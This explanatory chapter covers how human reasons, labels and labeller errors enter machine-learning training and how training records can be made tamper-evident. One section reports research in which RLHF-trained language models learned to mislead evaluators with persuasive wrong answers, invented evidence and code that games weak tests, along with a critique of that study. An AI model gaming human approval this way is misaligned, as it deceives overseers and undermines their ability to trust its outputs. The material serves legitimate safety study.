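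### Three places to put a reason

People can give reasons in many forms. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting them pick out the facts that mattered, state a threshold, score each fact's importance or explain themselves in free text. In most experiments so far, people have marked the regions of a picture that mattered. Researchers have also collected reasons through eye-tracking, reaction times and games.

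Coglianese and Crum describe three places where such information can enter training. The simplest is the training data. Developers can blur the parts of a picture that people did not mark, so the model learns less from them. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2022), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, altered training pictures for a system that detects attempts to fool an iris scanner. Its error rate was 16.37%, compared with 29.78% for the winner of a 2020 competition.

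Developers can also build the guidance into the model's architecture, though such changes usually suit only one type of model. Linsley and colleagues designed a component with separate pathways for the whole image and for local detail, and guided it with maps of what people found important.

The third option leaves the model alone and adds a term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty for departing from what people marked

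The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, and λ sets how much the reasons count. In the expense example, the labeller called the amount irrelevant, so a simple penalty would be the square of the model's weight on the amount. This penalty is 0 for the receipt model and 4 for the amount model. Their classification losses are equal, so the receipt model has the lower total loss for any λ above zero.

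### CYBORG: marked regions in the loss

Coglianese and Crum's main example of an added loss term is a method for spotting computer-generated faces. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one generated. The workers said which was which and highlighted the regions they had based their decision on, producing 10,750 annotations on 1,000 pairs. The researchers kept highlights only from correct answers, which left 1,821 pictures, and merged each picture's highlights into a map with values from 0 to 1.

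During training, the program makes a similar map for the model. Late in the network, the model still holds grids of numbers that correspond to places in the picture. The program adds these grids together, weighting each by how much it counts towards the model's answer, and rescales the result. The loss is then:

loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × squared difference between the two maps

Boyd and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight. They trained four standard networks ten times each and tested them on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 generated ones from six programs. Their measure was the chance that a model rates a random generated face as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages for StyleGAN3, a face generator that had supplied no training pictures:

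| Network | Labels only | Labels and marked regions | Labels only, seven times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.520 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| Inception v3 | 0.557 | 0.701 | 0.546 |
| Xception | 0.701 | 0.771 | 0.500 |

The marked regions helped all four networks here, but the results for other generators were less consistent. Xception did slightly worse with them on faces from ProGAN (0.725 instead of 0.740). On StarGANv2, no network scored above 0.52 with any of the three methods. The combined results support Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that seven times the data cannot match CYBORG, but DenseNet and ResNet did marginally better with the extra data on two of the six generators. One was StyleGAN2, which had also supplied some of the training faces.

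Boyd and colleagues tested whether steering the networks towards faces and away from backgrounds would be enough without any human marks. They replaced the human maps with automatic outlines of facial features. These helped less, so the human marks seem to have contained more specific information.

Asking for reasons may also have improved the labels. In an earlier study of the same pairs without highlighting, people did no better than chance, whereas Boyd and colleagues' workers were right 69.2% of the time. Boyd and colleagues suggest that highlighting made people spend longer on each pair. CYBORG doesn't train on the highlights from wrong answers, but they are worth keeping for investigators because they show which features misled people.

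### Correcting the model's own explanation

CYBORG's workers gave their reasons before training began, without knowing what the model would get wrong. In explanatory interactive learning, people instead respond to reasons that the model appears to be using. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced the approach with a method called CAIPI, which repeats four steps:

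1. The program picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation that highlights the words or picture regions behind it.
3. The person corrects the label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the highlighted parts that are irrelevant.
4. The program turns the correction into new training examples and retrains the model.

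The explanations come from a tool called LIME. It makes many altered copies of the example, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions for similar cases. It then highlights the parts of the example with the largest weights.

CAIPI turns a correction into training examples by copying the original, changing the irrelevant part and keeping the label. Suppose the expense system rightly refuses the claim for 740 without a receipt, but its explanation highlights the amount. The labeller marks the amount as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds a copy of the claim with a small amount, still without a receipt and still labelled as wrong to approve. The model can no longer fit the data by looking at the amount alone. But nobody has judged the small claim, and the labeller might have approved a bus fare without a receipt. The record should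 therefore distinguish the examples CAIPI generated from those a person labelled.

Teso and Kersting tested the idea on 70,000 pictures of clothing and other fashion items, each with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch indicated the type of item, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network got 97.8% of the training pictures right but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the test figure to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. Penalizing the model's sensitivity to the patch, using a 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons, gave 85.3%. The program, with no people involved, supplied perfect corrections for every picture, so the figures show what corrections can do at their best.

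Another experiment used small coloured grids that two different rules sorted identically, so nobody could tell from the labels alone which rule was meant. Simulated corrections clearly moved one type of model towards the chosen rule. They had little effect on another type, which tended to spread its weights over many features and kept using both rules. An investigator could therefore find the same reasons on file for two models when only one had followed them.

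The only human participants were 17 students, who watched a model learn to sort tiny pictures. When they saw only its predictions, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. With the same predictions, this rose to 65% when they also saw explanations that settled on the right rule, and fell to 12% when the explanations stayed wrong. With so few students the percentages are rough, but they suggest that people judge a model largely by its explanations, which is a problem if those explanations are inaccurate.

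Later researchers replaced LIME with faster tools and developed alternatives to the altered copies. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in which no method was best on every test. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 combinations of methods and settings on a model that sorts photographs into men and women. The combination that best focused the model on the person raised the overlap between its heat maps and the person's outline from 0.32 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, but lowered its accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%. Only two combinations were more accurate than the original model, and the larger gain amounts to about two of the 257 test pictures. The study again simulated the corrections, using ready-made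 outlines that included clothing, so a model could rely on stereotyped clothes and still appear to focus on the right place.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested how well people correct a model's explanations. They showed 713 participants blurred photographs with a box where a classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first of two experiments, their final boxes covered 76% of the face on average, but only 62% in difficult pictures. They did better when the original box was correct (80%) than when it was wrong (69%), partly because they could accept a correct box as it was. The order in which they saw good and bad boxes made little difference. There was no real classifier, so the study could not measure how the corrections would affect a model. The results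 suggest keeping the explanation each person saw along with their correction, since the correction depends partly on it.

### Did the model adopt the reasons?

If the finance department had recorded reasons, the firm's auditor could see whether the labeller who rejected the claim for 740 objected to the receipt or to the amount. The auditor might also find a correct label given for a bad reason. But a reason given for one case may not be a general rule. Dix and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers one job candidate because of a doctorate and many publications, and another because of industrial experience and large grants. An auditor who took either reason as a rule would think such a labeller inconsistent.

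It is much harder to show that the model came to rely on the same reasons. An improvement after training is weak evidence of this. One method raised the test score of a system that answers questions about pictures from 40.1% to 46.7% by training it with picture regions based on human judgements. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) repeated the training with regions chosen at random and got similar scores, even when the regions changed on every pass through the data. A model can therefore improve after training on genuine human reasons even if the content of those reasons has little to do with the improvement.

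*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that the training and testing were flawed. Many questions depended on things missing from the system's picture data, and more than half of the objects that one common matching method counted as relevant were irrelevant. Better data might well show a larger benefit from human marks, but a higher score alone would not show that the model based its answers on them.

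Heat maps can be wrong about the model, although they seem to offer a more direct check. Coglianese and Crum cite work in which simple changes to data preparation distorted the maps. When the map is also part of the training loss, the model may learn to produce a better map without changing how it decides. Boyd and colleagues found that models trained with CYBORG had maps closer to the human ones, but the team drew those maps with the same technique it had used in training.

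*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested this problem by comparing several ways of training models on guided explanations, then explaining the results with six tools. Guidance reduced reliance on some kinds of shortcut but not others. The training methods that most improved behaviour were not always those that most improved the explanations. Improvements carried over best to tools closely related to the one used in training, and less well to tools such as LIME that alter the input. A convincing map from the tool used in training is therefore poor evidence that the model adopted a labeller's reasons.

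Some researchers have tried to make the heat maps more dependable. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, agree that ordinary maps are a poor training signal. They train models to give stable explanations while discouraging shortcuts, and report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses altered pictures instead of heat maps to find the misleading cue and train the model not to rely on it.

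The other main objection is the work of supplying a reason for each example. Coglianese and Crum warn that developers may cut corners or settle for too little data. They add that an expert's reasons may stop helping once a model outperforms the expert. Teso and colleagues reply that in interactive training people need to correct only the faults the model shows, and that a few explanations can be worth many labels. *Teaching AI to Teach* (Crum, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) proposes training "teacher" models on human marks and using the teachers' maps to train further models. This saves labour, but the later models' files will contain a model's estimate of where people would have looked. An investigator can test whether any of these models relies on a marked region by changing that region and seeing whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

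## Mistakes, disagreement and cheating by the people who label

The training procedures described so far treat every label as correct, but labellers misread cases, change their minds, disagree with one another and occasionally cheat. Developers have ways of finding bad labels, but they first have to decide what makes a label wrong, which depends on why they wanted human judgements.

### Wrong by whose standard?

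Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that labellers can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labellers judge cases that the designers have no time to judge. A label is wrong if the designers would have given a different one, and they can overrule it whenever they like. Under evidence, labellers help to establish a fact about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. If the designers disagree with the labellers, the designers may be mistaken. Under authority, labellers settle the matter because they represent the public, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The designers can't call a label wrong just because they would have chosen differently.

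Suppose a labeller at the expenses firm marks the approval of a restaurant bill for 90 as wrong. If the labeller's job is to apply the finance director's policy, the firm can ask the director whether the label is a mistake. If the firm wanted to know whether the receipt was forged, the director's opinion doesn't settle the question. And if the firm has picked twenty employees by lot to decide what counts as reasonable spending, the director may dislike their verdict, but that doesn't make it a mistake.

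Coyne finds all three roles in published work. InstructGPT is an example of the extension role, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tested applicants for labelling work on how often they agreed with the researchers. In a 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as the evidence role. In jury learning, the developer chooses which groups of people should decide a question and in what proportion, which is closer to the authority role.

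Developers who want labellers to represent the public can defeat that purpose by removing those who disagree with them. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. A labeller told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and the file won't show which. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why labellers often agree so little, but he has not tested the idea. He recommends collecting labels separately for each quality. For example, the designers' preferences could govern style, while a representative panel decides whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

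### Combining several labels

Where a case has a right answer, developers can reduce mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such labellers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Voting makes things worse on questions that most labellers get wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

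The gain also shrinks when labellers share errors. If the three reach the same verdict for the same reason in half of all cases, and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. If they always share a verdict, the second and third labellers do not improve accuracy.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a formula from survey sampling to show how large this effect could be:

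effective number of labellers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of labellers, n is the number in each group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 48. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation directly for this kind of work, but even a weak correlation greatly reduces the result when the groups are large.

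Majority voting also gives a careless labeller the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is without anyone supplying the right answers. It starts with the majority label for each case as a provisional answer, and uses these answers to estimate how often each labeller marks right decisions as wrong and wrong decisions as right. Then it works out the answers again, giving more weight to the labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

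Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana marks a decision as wrong, but Ben and Carl outvote her by marking it as right. If right and wrong decisions are equally common, Ana's label gives odds of 9 to 1 that the decision was wrong. Ben's and Carl's labels each give odds of 1.5 to 1 that it was right, or 2.25 to 1 together. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the decision was wrong, which is an 80% chance.

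The standard version of this method still assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that every case has a right answer. If Ben and Carl share a misunderstanding, it may rate them as reliable and Ana as less so. It would also give lower ratings to a minority of labellers with a different view of what is offensive.

### Measuring agreement

Two labellers can agree often just because they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

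kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people agree on 80% of items and each labels 70% of items "right". By chance, they would both say "right" on 49% of items (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "wrong" on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each said "right" 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of about −0.11. An 80% agreement rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the labellers used each label.

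For larger groups or ratings on a scale, researchers use related measures. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated.

High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, because labellers can share a mistake. Nor is disagreement always a fault. Coyne argues that agreement statistics are appropriate when labels are used for extension or as evidence about facts, but not when labellers represent a population whose members differ. If 60% of a community finds a word offensive, that percentage is the finding, and a file that stores only the majority label loses it.

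### Finding individual mistakes

The simplest check is to slip in questions the developers have already answered, as Lightman and colleagues did for their mathematics labels. This tests the labeller, but it doesn't show which of their other answers are wrong.

Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, uses a model to look for individual labelling errors. Developers split the labelled data into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and use it to estimate the probability of each label for the examples it wasn't trained on. They then set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "wrong" is the average probability of "wrong" that the model gives to examples people labelled "wrong".

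Suppose that average is 0.70 in the expense archive. If a claim is labelled "right" but the model gives it a 0.75 chance of being "wrong", the method flags the label as a probable error. If the model gives it a 0.60 chance, the method doesn't flag the label, even though the model rates "wrong" as more likely than "right". Using the model's average confidence as the threshold allows for models whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low for one kind of case.

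A flagged label may be correct, so it needs a second look. When Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten well-known test sets in 2021, human reviewers confirmed only about half of the errors it proposed. The method also tends to miss consistent mistakes. If one strict labeller mistakenly marked forty similar claims as wrong, a model trained on most of them would learn to predict that label and would not flag the rest. Developers who correct flagged labels should keep the originals, because an earlier version of the system may have learned from them.

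### Labellers who contradict themselves

Asking a person the same question twice can reveal problems that a single label would not. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two public data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. People had rated chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points.

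PRISM found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. The figure was 55% in a far larger pool of similar pairs described in an appendix, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

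Carelessness is one explanation, but survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think both happen in labelling. They sorted the PRISM contradictions on identical text into types and attributed more than half to exchanges too trivial for anyone to have a real preference.

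PluriHarms also tested whether inconsistent raters change the outcome of a vote. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The size of this effect is uncertain, because it is unclear how the percentage follows from the counts in the appendix. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did.

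The measure of consistency in this test is also questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random selections of requests. But requests on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them may look less consistent than someone who condemns everything on the theme. This could explain some of the 13-point gap. The paper leaves open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

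The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on that answer. Developers can show each labeller 5–8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. The paper estimates that 500 repeats in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. The repeats would reveal unstable labels, but not a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else.

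### Experts who disagree with one another

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

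The intraclass correlation among the three psychiatrists' scores ranged from 0.087, for how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. By the usual guidelines, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three scores would raise the reliability for all qualities together from 0.27 to 0.53, which is still only fair. The psychiatrists disagreed most over answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

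Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One put avoiding harm first. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for setting out limits only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for setting out limits. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first had given a 4.

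Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a score that reflects no expert's judgement, and that developers should preserve the disagreement. Whether developers should do so depends on what the labels are for. If the designers want labellers to apply company policy, a one-sentence rule on whether answers must disclose that they come from an AI would probably remove much of this gap. If they want to learn what good practice is, the same rule would hide a real division among psychiatrists.

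Three people can show that experts may disagree this much, but not how often they do. The intraclass correlation also falls when the answers are of similar quality, even if the raters are no further apart. The paper describes 5 on its harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, which makes it hard to assess the claim that the third psychiatrist was strict throughout.

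### The state a labeller is in

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions may gradually change a labeller's standards, and that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Labellers at the same company may see similar material on similar schedules, so their standards could change in the same way.

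Collecting more labels would not remove a shift of this kind. In one of the paper's invented examples, 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. Overall preference for it then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the other. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small difference. If the two answers began equally likely and the drift penalty β were 0.1, the probability of the comforting answer would rise to about 77%.

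The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and reports no measurements of raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it's unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers. A developer could test the hypothesis using records of who made each label, when they made it and what material they had recently seen. If labellers' preferences stayed steady through long sessions, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would weaken the hypothesis.

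### Training people to fit the method

Labellers may also judge by a different standard from the one the training method assumes. Most methods that learn from comparisons between clips of an agent's behaviour assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People may instead prefer the clip with the better decisions, which researchers measure by regret, or how far each choice falls short of the best one available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high reward but made a poor decision.

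In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's labels into line with one assumption or the other. Participants compared routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. After everyone had learned the scoring, the researchers showed some people the total reward or regret of each route, trained others to work it out, and changed only the wording of the question for others.

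| What the researchers changed | People per group | Labels moved towards total reward? | Labels moved towards better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, then had them label another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

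Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced somewhat different labels from asking "Which path do you prefer?" Labels that fitted the assumption better usually, but not always, led to better learned rewards. In the same game, training people to judge by total reward changed their labels as intended, but the system learned less well from them than from labels by people without this training.

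The groups were small, and the researchers had taught participants what to value, which developers can't do when they are trying to find out what people value. Still, the results are a good reason to store the exact question and training materials with the labels. Training of this kind is reasonable when labellers are applying the designers' judgement to more cases, but it would compromise a panel whose authority depends on its independence.

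### AI-written labels and sabotage

Some labels don't reflect the judgement of the person whose name is on them. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which reports that several contractors lost their jobs for having an AI system do their work. Their job was to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, including some in real users' conversations. One admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was the termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

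Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast completion. They were instructed in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it was unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The report can't show what share of labels came from AI, because it relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, and the dismissals include only people who were caught.

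The usual checks may miss labels that contractors took from a chatbot. A chatbot's judgements may well be steadier than a tired person's, and contractors who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other and share its errors. Kappa could then rise even as the labels became less independent. The training record would also wrongly list people's names beside a model's judgements. A developer could therefore believe that a system came from assisted training when it came partly from autonomous learning.

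Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference. It may not when there are many labels. If 80% of honest labellers prefer one answer and 2% of labels come from someone who always reverses the honest choice, the share of labels favouring that answer falls only to 78.8%. The damage would be greater if that person had supplied most of the labels on a rare topic.

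Repeated questions would expose someone who clicks at random, but not someone who reliably picks the worst answer, because that person's answers are consistent. Questions with known answers would catch both. Dawid and Skene's method could even use the saboteur's answers, since a labeller who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time.

### When training makes mistakes harder to spot

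An honest, careful labeller can still approve a wrong answer if it is convincing, and a system that learns from approval may get better at producing such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. The team trained one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models based on human judgements. They trained the other to write short programs and, as a stand-in for human checking, rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

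People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved wrong answers more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
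|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the later answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more. After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

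Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three settings and found no support there for the original claim. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in systems in public use. The results in the other two settings remain in doubt until someone repeats those experiments with the bugs fixed.

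## What a training record contains and how it is protected

An investigator who suspects that a strict, confused or dishonest labeller affected a system needs to know which labels each labeller gave, what each labeller saw, which instructions applied and how the developer used the labels in training. If the developer has something to lose from the investigation, the investigator also needs some assurance that nobody edited the record after the problem began.

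### One entry written out

Suppose the expenses firm kept everything. Its entry for one judgement, on a claim for 560 with a receipt, might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 3,902 |
| Item the labeller saw | Claim 88-0417: hotel, two nights, 560, receipt attached |
| Facts the model received | Receipt missing: no. Over 500: yes |
| Decision judged | Approve |
| Label | Wrong |
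| Reason | "Too expensive for two nights" |
| Labeller | L-07 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 16:42, after 11 seconds |
| Instructions | Version 3 ("Be strict about large amounts") |
| Second labeller | L-12: approval is right |
| Settlement | Reviewer R-02 chose "wrong", citing version 3 |
| Data version | 5 |
| Use in training | Run 8, update 2,114 |

The labeller saw a hotel bill, while the model received only two facts about it. The entry should include both the bill and those facts, because L-07's objection to the price per night may be reasonable, but the model may still learn a cruder rule from it about large claims. If the firm had stored only the final verdict, nobody could tell that L-12 had disagreed. Recording the version of the instructions helps show whether the labeller or the firm was being strict. If L-07 approved similar claims under version 2, the new instructions are the likelier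 cause of the refusals.

Some details apply to the whole training run, so the firm needs to store them only once. They include the starting parameters, the step size, the software version and the random seed, which is the number a program uses to generate its apparently random choices. Here the seed fixes the order of the labels, and in the earlier two-label example that order determined whether the system refused a claim. The firm should also save copies of the model during training. If it saves one every hundred updates, an auditor could load the copy from update 2,100, repeat the next 13 updates and see exactly what L-07's label changed.

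Other training methods need more fields. An entry for a comparison needs both answers, and an entry for a live mark needs the version of the policy the trainer was watching. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, an investigator also needs the reward model, the rollouts, their scores and the strength of the drift penalty.

### The operating log

When the system refuses the employee's claim for 620, the refusal goes into the operating log. A useful log entry contains the facts of the claim, the time, the chance of approval that the model calculated, the outcome and any later correction by a person. It should also contain the model's version, which links the log to the training record. If the firm has retrained the model since the refusal and the version isn't in the log, an auditor could spend weeks studying labels that didn't affect the refusal.

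Material can move from the log of ordinary use into the training record. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The conversation then enters the record as the item judged, with the click as its label.

### What developers keep in practice

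Public documentation is usually much less detailed than the expense entry. A common model for it is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. The creators of a data set answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. A datasheet describes the data set as a whole, so an auditor could learn from it that the firm's finance staff labelled the claims, but not who labelled claim 88-0417.

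Some researchers do release individual marks. Each entry in the public files of PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of labels on mathematical steps, includes a code for the labeller, the date and time, the time spent and whether it was a test question. OpenAI also published the labelling instructions, but not the models it trained on the labels, so outsiders can study the judgements but not their effect on the models. DICES, a data set that Google researchers released in 2023, contains separate safety verdicts from more than 100 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations. It also gives the raters' age group, gender and ethnicity, so anyone can check which groups disagreed.

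Olmo 3, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has one of the fullest public training records. The institute released it in November 2025 with its training data, code and saved models from several stages. The record is detailed but contains few human judgements. Many of its preference pairs match an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better, and no person judged those pairs.

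### Hashes and Merkle trees

A developer that fears blame could rewrite its record, so an outsider needs a way to detect changes. A hash function provides one by turning any file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 32 bytes. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer can give an auditor the hash when training ends and keep the record private. If it later hands over an altered record, that record's hash won't match the one the auditor holds.

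With one hash for the whole record, the auditor would need every entry in order to check any of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, build one for training data as follows:

1. Hash every entry.
2. Put the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, duplicating the last one if the number is odd.
3. Repeat until a single hash, called the root, is left.

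The firm gives the root to the auditor. Suppose the record has four entries, A, B, C and D. To prove that A was in the record, the firm supplies A, the hash of B, and the hash that covers C and D. The auditor hashes A, combines the result with B's hash, combines that with the hash for C and D, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so the auditor can check one entry among 1,048,576 (2^20) with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

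Short entries need extra protection because an outsider might guess them. If the firm hashed only the two facts and the label, there would be eight possible entries, and anyone could hash all eight to see which one matched. Xu and colleagues add a random number to a model's parameters before hashing them. Doing the same for each entry would prevent this guessing.

A matching hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the firm handed over the root. The entry may still have been false from the start, and the firm may have left out other labels or never trained on this one. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish the integrity of a record from the correctness of the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report, where cryptography can guarantee that the report came from a particular website but not that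 it is accurate. L-07's forty strict labels would likewise pass every check even if all of them were mistakes, and so would labels that a contractor had copied from a chatbot.

### Replaying parts of the training

To check that a model really came from the stored labels, someone has to repeat at least some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a log for this purpose in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves copies of the model's parameters, the data points used to get from one copy to the next, signatures of those data points, and settings such as the loss and the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes). A checker loads one copy, repeats the recorded update and compares the result with the next copy. The test, as given in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), amounts to:

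distance between the saved parameters and the recomputed ones ≤ tolerance

In the two-label example, the bias was −0.50 after the first label, and a "right" label on a small claim with a receipt raised it to 0.12. A checker who repeats the second step will also get 0.12. If the firm had trained on the label "wrong" and changed it to "right" in the log afterwards, the saved bias would be −0.88, and the test would fail.

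Replaying the training can't show whether an example in the log was swapped for another with the same effect. Every small claim with a receipt and a "right" label changes this model in the same way, so the firm could replace one with another and replay would still produce the same model. An auditor could detect the swap if the firm had given them a hash of the data and their order before training began.

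Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most training vary in the order they use. The checker will reject honest work if the tolerance is too tight, but a dishonest trainer can hide small changes if it is too loose.

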